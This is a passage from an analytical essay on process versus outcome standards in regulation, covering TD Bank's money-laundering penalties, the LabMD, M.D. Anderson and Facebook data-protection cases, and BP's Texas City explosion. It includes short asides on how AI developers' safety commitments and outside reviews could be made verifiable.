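The budget also affected what the software looked for, because every alert takes an analyst's time. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would reduce false alarms or have no effect. In September 2019 a committee of senior executives learned that TD had never scored 1.6 million customers for risk. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against any work specific to these customers, partly because it would compete with other projects. It also discussed how to align what staff told regulators.

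In the terms of the Hand formula, TD counted the burden of precautions but gave little weight to the harm they would prevent, most of which fell on other people. Knight bore the cost of its own accident, whereas TD could make money from a launderer's account and, without the threat of a penalty, had little financial reason to look harder at such accounts. Its sales staff remarked of one group of customers, later found suspicious, that the cash made the relationship so lucrative.

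### How the laundering became evidence

Three money-laundering networks moved about $671 million through TD. The largest, run by Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million between January 2018 and February 2021. Sze carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts held in other people's names. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing his transactions. TD left his name off more than 500 cash reports, although he had made the transactions in person.

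A second network, posing as a wholesale jewellery business, moved about $123 million through shell companies. TD filed no suspicious activity report on it for over a year, until law enforcement contacted the bank. The third network withdrew drug money from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees helped it by opening accounts and issuing dozens of cards, and about $39 million passed through the accounts.

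The total proves little about the programme, since any bank of TD's size will handle some criminal money. The failures that investigators traced to particular gaps are stronger evidence. FinCEN found that the cash scenarios TD had switched off in 2011 would have produced more than 150 alerts about the jewellery group. A later review found that six other scenarios had missed Sze's transactions because they were poorly designed. Sze had tried many banks and said that TD's policies were by far the most permissive. His view is useful because regulators can rarely compare how different banks dealt with the same criminal.

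The laundering also exposed failures of implementation. Branch staff noticed Sze, and one store manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Throughout 2020, the officer responsible for the US programme received reports in which purchases of bank checks by Sze's network stood out as extreme. She did not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, her only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

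The programme offence did not depend on the laundering. Prosecutors dated it from January 2014, four years before the earliest laundering they described. The size of the fine also reflects a process standard. The Act allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a functional programme, and the Justice Department sought the maximum for the first time, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. At that rate, the almost 3,600 days from January 2014 to October 2023 come to about $1.8 billion. TD received a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and for starting to repair its programme, which would lower the fine to about $1.44 billion. The actual fine was $1.43 billion. This calculation does not use the amount of money laundered.

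According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), TD also became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The laundering was part of that crime, and the bank accepted responsibility for what its employees had done.

### Penalties and monitors

The Justice Department's penalties totalled $1.89 billion, including $452 million in forfeited money. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever against a bank, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The agencies credited some of these payments against each other, which reduced the combined total to about $3.1 billion. Alongside its fine, the OCC restricted the bank's growth (OCC, 2024), which may affect a bank committed to expansion more than a single payment.

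TD must pay for independent monitors, for three years under the plea agreement and four under the settlement with FinCEN. FinCEN chooses its monitor from candidates the bank proposes, and can reject them all. TD may not hire the monitor's firm for two years after the monitorship ends. A separate consultant is reviewing transactions since 2018 to find those TD should have reported, with a final report due by April 2027. Another consultant is assessing whether the programme works, including whether it has enough staff and managers support it.

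This is a much deeper check than TD's own auditors had made. When they tested the bank's process for assessing risk, they confirmed only that controls existed and did not check whether anyone was using them properly. Knight's compliance department had made a similar mistake.

### Millions of reports

Banks have long complained that the system rewards paperwork more than catching criminals. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from financial institutions in fiscal year 2023, but their usefulness is much harder to measure. A 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

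Reports can also be useful when analysed together. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). But this doesn't show that the millions of other reports were worth writing.

The penalties encourage banks to file too many reports. At the time of the TD settlement, a bank that wilfully failed to file a report could face a penalty of up to $278,937, depending on the size of the transaction, whereas a needless report takes some of an analyst's time. A cautious bank will therefore report doubtful cases, even if that gives investigators more reports to search through.

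TD's filings show that a count of reports can reveal little. The bank reported more than 70% of the transactions by Sze's network, many of them late, but it named Sze as a subject in only six reports, which covered less than 10% of his illicit activity at the bank. TD also filed nearly 2,000 cash reports, covering over $85 million, on a company that claimed to be a travel agency, but never filed a suspicious activity report on that cash. Staff completed the forms without asking why a travel agency needed so many.

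However, the case complicates the argument for less paperwork. TD's managers also wanted fewer false alarms, and they got them by monitoring less activity. A bank may file fewer reports because it has stopped wasting effort or because it has stopped looking for suspicious activity, and a regulator needs some way to tell which.

### FinCEN's attempt to rewrite the rule

FinCEN has been trying to revise the programme rule since 2020. In July 2024 it proposed requiring "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" programmes, built on a formal risk assessment and overseen by the board of directors. The proposal drew 86 public comments. A few commenters supported its flexibility. Others called it too prescriptive, said the risk assessment would become a box-ticking exercise, or asked FinCEN to clarify that an effective programme need not be perfect.

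In April 2026 FinCEN withdrew that proposal and published another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the existing supervision for its "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". The new proposal separates establishing a programme from maintaining it, which is essentially the distinction between design and implementation. To establish a programme, a bank must design all the required parts and keep them up to date as its business changes. To maintain it, the bank must carry out the programme "in all material respects".

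The distinction would matter most for enforcement. Under the proposal, regulators could still act against any bank that failed to establish a proper programme. Once a bank had established one, FinCEN would generally bring an enforcement action only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bank regulators acting on FinCEN's behalf would have to give it 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. Auditors could not substitute their judgment for the bank's. FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement useful information.

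Despite FinCEN's emphasis on outcomes, the 2026 proposal remains a process standard. In 2020 FinCEN considered defining an effective programme partly by whether it provided highly useful information to the government. Under the 2026 text, a programme is effective if the bank establishes and maintains it as the rule requires. Providing useful information would count in the bank's favour when FinCEN decides whether to act, but a bank could comply without providing any.

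The other federal bank regulators have backed the approach with matching proposals, including one from the Federal Reserve in July. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, objects that many of the most important expectations appear only in the proposal's explanatory preamble, whose legal weight is less certain. FinCEN also uses the preamble to warn banks against "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements without detecting crime. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. In November FinCEN proposed changes to the separate rule on customer checks, and the FDIC (2026), another bank regulator, welcomed the changes.

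TD would almost certainly have broken the proposed rule as well. By not adapting its monitoring to Zelle, it failed to keep its programme's design up to date, and its other failures were clearly systemic. Smaller cases would be harder to judge, because design and implementation can be difficult to tell apart. FinCEN lists software that misses "material volumes or types of transactions" as an example of poor implementation, but TD's software missed most transactions because managers had chosen to leave them out, which looks more like a design failure. Since the proposal protects banks only from action over lesser failures of implementation, a bank facing enforcement would have good reason to argue that its design was sound.

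The proposal also assumes that banks understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is probably true of most banks. But when a regulator found that TD was not monitoring domestic transfers, the bank said it had historically rated them as low-risk. It later searched for the analysis behind that rating and found none. Examiners under the new rule could still ask whether a bank's risk assessment was reasonably designed, and they would need to ask for the evidence behind it.

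## Data protection at LabMD, M.D. Anderson and Facebook

Knight, Two Sigma and TD Bank all settled or pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether "reasonably designed" was clear enough to enforce. Two medical organizations that lost control of patients' data challenged their regulators in court, and both won. In 2018 LabMD, a small laboratory, persuaded an appeals court that an order to build a reasonably designed security programme was too vague. In 2021 M.D. Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, got a $4.3 million penalty overturned because it had an encryption "mechanism", although it had left thousands of computers unencrypted. At Facebook the weak point was the outside assessor, who found the company's privacy controls effective over a period when a political consultancy was obtaining data on as many as 87 million users.

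### The shared folder at LabMD

LabMD tested samples for cancer and kept records on the patients. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. She set it to share her "My Documents" folder with a network with at least two million users online at any time. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

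Judge Gerald Tjoflat, in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), described how the file reached the government. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded it in February 2008 and offered to sell its help to LabMD, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD refused the offer and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

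The FTC brought its case under a general ban on "unfair" business practices. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury to consumers or be likely to, so applying the ban means judging both conduct and results. LabMD had firewalls, antivirus software and staff training, but the FTC's 2013 complaint listed many gaps. For example, some computers ran operating systems that their makers no longer supported, and staff could email patient data to their personal accounts. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the agency had not shown that anyone was hurt or likely to be. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed the decision. They held that the disclosure to Tiversa was itself a harm to privacy, and that leaving the file open to millions of strangers was likely to cause more harm.

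The commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed to protect the security, confidentiality, and integrity of personal information". LabMD had to put someone in charge, assess its risks, adopt and test reasonable safeguards, choose capable suppliers and keep the programme up to date. It also had to hire an outside professional to assess the programme every two years for twenty years. The wording was standard, and IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, traces the template to the FTC's 2002 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly. Most companies accepted such orders in settlements, but LabMD appealed, although it had stopped operating by 2016.

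### An order too vague to enforce

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could be an unfair practice, but objected to the FTC's order. Breaking an FTC order could cost a company up to $41,484 a day, or about $15 million a year. The court reasoned that a company facing such penalties must be able to tell from the order what it has to do.

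Tjoflat tested the order by imagining a hearing. The FTC argues that LabMD's programme is not reasonably designed because it lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. Because the order doesn't mention *x*, the judge has no basis for preferring either expert, and the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge told LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, she would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had violated it. The FTC might then ask for *y* and *z*, until the court was in effect running the company.

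This reasoning is open to question. Judges and juries routinely choose between opposing experts in negligence cases, and Tjoflat himself traced the FTC's standard to negligence law. He also assumed that the FTC would need "clear and convincing" evidence, the burden for contempt of court. But LabMD's order came from the FTC, and *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Megan Gray, 2018) says that the government only has to show that a violation of an agency order is more likely than not. A judge applying that test could perhaps have sided with the more persuasive expert.

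Still, a court in a negligence case examines one past accident and whether particular precautions were missing. The FTC's order required LabMD to keep its whole programme reasonable for twenty years, with a possible penalty for every day it fell short. It seems fair to expect more detail in such an order.

A requirement that something be "reasonably designed" can still be enforceable after the decision. The SEC's market access rule uses that phrase but also specifies controls, so the SEC could point to one that Knight lacked. The FTC could not do this with LabMD, because the FTC's order required only "reasonable safeguards" against whatever risks the company itself identified.

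Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have obtained an enforceable order by limiting its complaint to LimeWire. The order would then have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. An inspector could check that quickly, but the order would not have addressed the outdated operating systems or the emails to personal accounts. The SEC had criticized Knight for a similarly narrow fix after Knight's 2011 trading error.

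Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, noted that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording and were now in doubt. The firm expected the agency to tailor future orders to the specific faults it found. From 2019 the FTC did roughly that, keeping the general duty to run a security programme but adding particular measures, such as yearly staff training, limits on who could reach sensitive data, monitoring for intrusions, prompt software updates and encryption. It also began to require a senior executive to certify compliance every year. When the FTC accuses a company of omitting a measure, it can often point to that measure in an order of this kind, and the general duty still covers risks that nobody listed.

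AI developers' safety commitments often have the same weakness as LabMD's order. If a regulator sued over Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards", each side could easily find an expert to support its position. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to hold it to its commitments would do better to copy the later FTC orders, which set a general duty and list minimum measures under it.

### Three lost devices at M.D. Anderson

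M.D. Anderson's dispute was with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law on health information. One rule requires hospitals to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" electronic patient data. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Another rule forbids hospitals from disclosing patient data without permission.

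The hospital had known for years that it needed encryption. A thief stole a laptop with data on about 4,000 of its patients in 2005, and the hospital's 2006 security manual required staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices. The hospital took much longer to encrypt the devices. The dates below come from the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2018), the first decision in the case, and from a 2019 decision on the hospital's appeal within the department.

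| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2007 | The hospital rates the security of mobile media as a high risk. |
| 2008 | It announces a project to encrypt laptops and desktops. |
| 2009 | It puts laptop encryption on hold for lack of money. None of its several thousand laptops is encrypted. |
| August 2011 | It has still not started on the laptops. |
| April 30, 2012 | A thief steals an unencrypted laptop with data on 29,021 patients from an employee's home. |
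| May 2012 | Mass encryption of laptops begins. |
| July 2012 | A trainee loses an unencrypted USB drive with data on 2,264 patients. |
| September 2012 | The hospital starts handing out encrypted USB drives. |
| January 2013 | It reports that it has encrypted 98% of the computers it centrally manages. |
| November 2013 | A visiting researcher loses an unencrypted USB drive with data on 3,598 patients. More than 4,400 computers, over 10% of the total, are still unencrypted. |

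The hospital reported the three losses itself. For its failure to encrypt, HHS imposed a penalty of $2,000 a day for the 674 days from March 24, 2011 to January 25, 2013, or $1,348,000. It added $1.5 million for each of the two years in which the hospital lost data, for a total of $4,348,000.

### HHS's argument and the court's answer

HHS argued that having a mechanism means having one that works. Steven Kessel, the administrative judge who made the first decision, accepted that the rules gave hospitals a lot of freedom in how they protected data and didn't require them to encrypt particular devices. But he thought whatever method a hospital chose had to be effective. Once M.D. Anderson had chosen to encrypt its devices, "it was obligated to make it work". He called its delay shocking because the hospital had itself identified the risk many times.

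The hospital replied that encryption was optional, because the regulations label it "addressable" rather than "required". The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2019) rejected this reading. A hospital must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it is not, the hospital must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure if that is reasonable. M.D. Anderson had never written down a reason, and its compliance office had told staff in a September 2012 presentation that encrypting thumb drives was reasonable and appropriate.

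HHS was in effect treating the hospital's plan as a standard the hospital had written for itself. The hospital objected that HHS was using candid risk assessments the hospital had handed over voluntarily. The worry is reasonable, but the hospital could not lawfully have avoided this evidence by keeping no records, because the rules required it to analyse its risks, much as the SEC's rules required Two Sigma to review its procedures.

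The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, sided with the hospital in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). Judge Andrew Oldham relied on the rule's wording, which requires only "a mechanism". M.D. Anderson's policy required staff to encrypt data on portable devices, and the hospital gave them encrypted drives and training in how to use them. It could also encrypt emails and some files. In Oldham's view, the three unencrypted devices meant only that three people had ignored the mechanism or that the hospital had not enforced it rigorously enough. The rule did not specify how well the mechanism had to work or how consistently the hospital had to enforce it.

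To show the consequences of HHS's view, Oldham imagined a hospital that pays millions of dollars for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives. A factory worker accidentally leaves three unencrypted, and a thief steals those three. Oldham argued that HHS would find a violation even though the regulation does not demand "bulletproof protection". He is right that Kessel's strongest sentences amount to an outcome standard. Kessel wrote that hospitals must make all systems with patient data inaccessible to unauthorized users, which no hospital can guarantee.

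M.D. Anderson differs from the example, however. Three failures in a million are compatible with an excellent procedure, whereas the hospital had encrypted no laptops by August 2011, several months into the penalty period. By the dates in HHS's decisions, the encrypted drives that Oldham cited arrived only after the laptop theft and the first lost drive. The hospital did have a written policy throughout. But if a written policy is enough, an organization that adopts a mechanism and barely carries it out has complied with the rule. Oldham treated the choice as one between any mechanism and a perfect one, and passed over the middle position of requiring a mechanism that works reasonably well.

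He answered that HHS could write a better rule. A regulated organization should be able to rely on the text, and "a mechanism" is a strange way to require that most laptops be encrypted. TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, credited the court with several good points about HHS's approach but found parts of the opinion unrealistic.

The court had three other reasons for cancelling the penalty. First, it held that a hospital discloses data only when it acts to release the data to someone outside, so losing a device is not enough. HHS conceded that it could not prove anyone outside had received the data. Second, HHS gave no good reason for penalizing M.D. Anderson but not Cedars-Sinai, another hospital, where a burglar had stolen an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. Third, HHS had used a yearly cap of $1.5 million when the law set $100,000 for this level of fault. Once the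 case reached the court, HHS admitted that it could not defend a penalty of more than $450,000.

The court's reading of the disclosure rule turns it into an outcome standard that is very hard to enforce. When a thief takes a laptop, the evidence of what happens to the data goes with it. Kessel had warned that a hospital could "cast ePHI to the winds" (ePHI is electronic patient data) and escape a penalty unless HHS found someone who had read it. Under the two readings together, a hospital can have a mechanism that it mostly fails to use, lose thousands of records, and break neither rule.

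M.D. Anderson's internal targets were much clearer than the regulation, which set no deadline and didn't specify what devices to encrypt or how many. In June 2012 its parent, the University of Texas System, set a target of encrypting 100% of university laptops by August 31. Anyone with an inventory of the laptops could have checked on September 1 whether the target had been met.

The same differences affect promises about AI. The examples below are invented.

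| A developer's promise | What the developer could offer as proof |
|---|---|
| "We will maintain reasonable safeguards against misuse." | An expert who considers its programme reasonable |
| "We will implement a mechanism to block misuse." | A filter on one product, or perhaps a policy telling staff to install filters |
| "Before release, every model with High capability will run behind a filter that blocks at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. We will repeat the test every month." | Dated test results for every such model |

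The last promise also has faults. The developer may tune its filter to the fixed set of requests, and 95% may be far too low for some kinds of harm. But an outsider can argue about those faults because the promise includes numbers. A later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model depended on a similarly small piece of wording in the company's safety framework.

### Nine assertions at Facebook

A clearly worded order is of limited use if the person checking compliance asks the wrong questions. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook settled charges that the company had misled users about privacy. As quoted by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, it barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave third parties to users' information, or what it did to verify those parties' privacy protections. The order also required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and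 protect users' information. An independent professional had to assess the programme after the first six months and then every two years.

FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies "are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Another official said the FTC did not want an auditor who would simply approve the companies' procedures.

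Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess its privacy controls. For the two years to February 11, 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. According to EPIC, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016, so the collection fell within the periods that PwC assessed in 2015 and 2017. The data came from a personality quiz on Facebook that gathered information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook had allowed apps to collect friends' data, but its rules barred the quiz's maker from passing the data on. The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015, fourteen months before the later period ended.

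According to Gray, Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, had both chosen an audit model called attestation. In this model, the company's managers write statements, called assertions, about what their programme does and list the controls that support each one. The assessor, PwC in Facebook's case, tests the controls and then gives an opinion measured against the managers' assertions, which helps explain PwC's conclusion. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said its programme had nine assertions and 61 controls.

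Gray called such assessments potentially circular because managers assert that their programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. She quoted a security expert who compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that it got over. Google's assessments covered only seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and staff working on it. Another expert she cited said that one kind of checker confirms that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a more thorough one tries to set a weak password to see whether the system accepts it.

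The charge of circularity is partly unfair to PwC, since its report had a section on the tests it performed and their results. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), an article from a regulatory news service, describes one fault that PwC found, weak monitoring of the device makers to which Facebook gave access to data. Facebook then changed the control, and later tests found no exceptions. But management chose what PwC tested. This is a serious limit, because FTC privacy cases usually concern something the company overlooked or failed to explain to users, and managers are unlikely to write an assertion about a risk they have overlooked.

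Outsiders cannot tell how well PwC tested Facebook's checks on app developers, because large parts of the public reports are blacked out. The FTC could read more of the reports but still had questions about their scope. In June 2015 it asked for PwC to verify in detail how far the assessment covered each company Facebook had bought. PwC replied to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the letter. PwC wrote that it had left independently run affiliates out of its assessment, though it did test any Facebook controls those affiliates used. It also offered to speak to FTC staff directly. When the FTC asked a similar question in 2017, Facebook answered at length, and PwC added a short letter confirming that Facebook's description matched its report.

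The FTC had asked PwC a question, and the answer came back through Facebook, the company PwC was assessing. Nothing in these letters suggests that PwC was dishonest, but the FTC already had a better model. Its 2014 settlement with Consumer Portfolio Services required the monitor's contract to give FTC staff access to the monitor's employees and working papers.

The privacy expert Bob Gellman had warned the FTC during a case against Uber that an assessment "can be worthless" if the company has too much control over it, IAPP recounted. Any outside review of an AI developer, including Anthropic's planned yearly review of "procedural compliance", could have a similar problem if the reviewer may not look for risks that the developer's framework leaves out.

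### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The government alleged that Facebook had deceived users about who could see their data and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had repeatedly found the programme's controls effective, but these assessments protected neither Facebook nor its users. Because the company settled, no court had to decide whether the programme clause was any clearer than the one in LabMD's order. The ban on misrepresentation gave the government a stronger case, because it could compare what Facebook told users with what Facebook did.

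The new order changed the assessor's job considerably by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on statements by Facebook's managers. The FTC approves the assessor and can remove it. The assessor also reports to a privacy committee of independent board members, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. According to MLex, the privacy programme must address ten specific areas. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter.

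The first assessment under the order covered six months. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, announced in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the company had sent it to the FTC, the Department of Justice and the board's committee. He wrote that the agreement had already improved virtually every part of the company's approach to privacy. The assessor nevertheless found gaps and weaknesses. In its reply to the FTC, Facebook agreed with three broad observations and promised to strengthen its privacy department so that it could work as an independent compliance function.

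The new rules are probably part of the reason the report was more critical. An assessor that chooses its own tests can find things that managers did not list, and one that the FTC can remove has less reason to please the company. But the assessor and the privacy programme had both changed since PwC's reports, so the comparison is rough.

The order also did little to limit what data Facebook could collect or use. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports a criticism that the settlement imposed reporting requirements more than changes to privacy. The assessor had described a "foundational redesign" of Facebook's safeguards and praised its compliance documents. But outsiders again received only a redacted report and could not tell whether users had more privacy than before. They could see, however, that Facebook had deleted its facial recognition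 templates, which the order had not required.

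## BP Texas City and safety judged by injury rates

In several of the earlier cases, procedures existed mainly on paper, but judging companies by their results can also mislead. The usual measure of workplace safety is the injury rate, and at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, it was about a third of the industry average. On March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured another 180.

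The injury rate mainly reflected personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. (Here "process" means an operation that handles dangerous chemicals and is unrelated to process standards.) The two depend on different precautions. Handrails and gloves don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken alarm, so a refinery can get better at preventing falls while an explosion becomes more likely. Explosions are also so rare that a year's injury figures usually won't include injuries from one.

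### How the tower overflowed

According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the accident happened while staff were restarting a unit that made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed, contrary to the written procedure.

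The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The gauge had shown the level falling as the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. For six minutes the valves sent liquid into a drum that was too small to hold it. Liquid shot out of the drum's tall, open stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

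All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. Most of the dead and injured did not need to be nearby during the restart. The drum and stack followed a design from the 1950s and had no flare, a device that safely burns off escaping gas. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting one, but the company chose a cheaper option.

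### The best injury rate ever

BP tracked the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. The official version of this rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death the same as an injury. In a workforce of 1,800, roughly the number BP employed at Texas City, one death would raise the rate by less than 0.06.

In May 2004 a contractor at the refinery died in a fall. In July the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. In September hot water and steam killed two workers who were opening a pipe.

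The injury rate also affected pay. Under the bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, half of the award depended on cost targets and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate. On March 15, 2005, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

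### Warnings and budget cuts

That plan was the latest of many warnings. In 2002 a new site director thought the refinery's equipment was in complete decline and ordered a study. It found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and raised serious concerns about a major accident. A follow-up report traced the refinery's condition to its budget. Capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. When BP took over in 1999, it told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe and refused to cut that much, but Texas City came close to the target.

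The 2002 study recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks. The refinery's managers also concentrated on infrastructure and paid less attention to the units that processed the chemicals. In March 2004 a pipe in one of those units ruptured and caused a $30 million fire. Staff had found during a maintenance shutdown that the pipe was thinning, but restarted the unit without repairing it.

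In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. BP's refining executives had meanwhile asked for another 25% budget cut, and the refinery's manager had persuaded them to restore less than half of it. As at TD Bank, executives put the budget first even though people inside the company had described the danger clearly.

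Improving injury rates made these warnings easier to discount. A BP vice president responsible for refinery safety told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a measure of results can do harm. BP might still have put off the repairs without the good figures, but it would have had one less reason to.

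### Leading and lagging indicators

On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel thought other companies made the same mistake, partly because federal rules required them to record only injury rates.

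BP had less excuse than most companies for judging safety by injury rates. After three accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, it acknowledged to the British regulator that injury figures could create a false sense of security. In 2004 three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article making much the same point. Yet in June 2005, three months after the explosion, BP prepared a paper on its "safety story" that discussed deaths and injury rates but included no measure of process safety.

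The panel distinguished lagging indicators, which count past failures such as injuries or leaks, from leading indicators, which track things believed to affect future safety, such as how much equipment is overdue for inspection. Texas City had figures of both kinds.

| Measure at Texas City | Kind | Record before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | Lagging, mainly personal safety | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
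| Leaks and other losses of containment | Lagging, process safety | 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003, 607 in 2004 |
| Completion rate for process safety tasks | Leading, process safety | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | Leading, process safety | 2,105 in 2002, 1,641 in 2003, 1,788 in 2004 |

The case against injury rates does not apply to every outcome measure. Leaks are also an outcome, and although most hurt nobody, an explosion like the one at Texas City begins with one. But the refinery learned little from its leaks. The unit's drum and stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only two as safety matters. Liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range during most restarts in the previous five years, and managers had not reviewed these episodes.

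An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it treated few complaints about false or offensive answers as evidence that its model would not help someone build a weapon. A record of safeguard failures that caused no harm would be much more useful, and closer to BP's count of leaks.

Leading indicators can also mislead. BP's data showed almost no overdue inspections at its Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but the panel's consultants found several vessels overdue for inspection and numerous overdue pipe inspections there. The refineries also counted inspections differently, with Toledo counting each point where staff measured a pipe's thickness and Carson counting whole piping systems, each with many such points. Equipment can also fail when every inspection is up to date.

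Pay may influence these measures too. The process safety manager at Texas City observed that the completion rate for safety tasks had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Putting the rate back in the formula might have led staff to finish more repairs, or just to mark more of them as finished.

### The process standard already in force

Texas City is also an awkward case for supporters of process standards, because the refinery was already subject to one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, had issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) after several disasters, including a 1989 explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 people. The standard's stated purpose, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous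 chemicals*, is "preventing or minimizing the consequences of catastrophic releases".

A company covered by the standard must collect accurate information about its chemicals and equipment, analyse what could go wrong, and write operating procedures based on what it learns. It must train its workers and keep equipment in good condition. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* also lists safety reviews before startup, reviews of planned changes, investigations of incidents and plans for emergencies. The company must audit its own compliance every three years. The standard leaves much of the detail to the company, as the SEC's compliance rule does for investment advisers.

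BP had analysed the hazards of the unit, but none of its analyses identified the danger of overfilling the tower and flooding the drum. This was a design failure, but most of the other faults were failures of implementation:

- OSHA's rules had for years required a study of the unit's pressure relief system, but the refinery had not completed it.
- Managers knew before the restart that the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, and did not have them repaired.
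- BP's policy required a safety review before startup, including a check that non-essential people had left the area. Staff carried out none of its steps.
- Someone had marked an outdated startup procedure as current.

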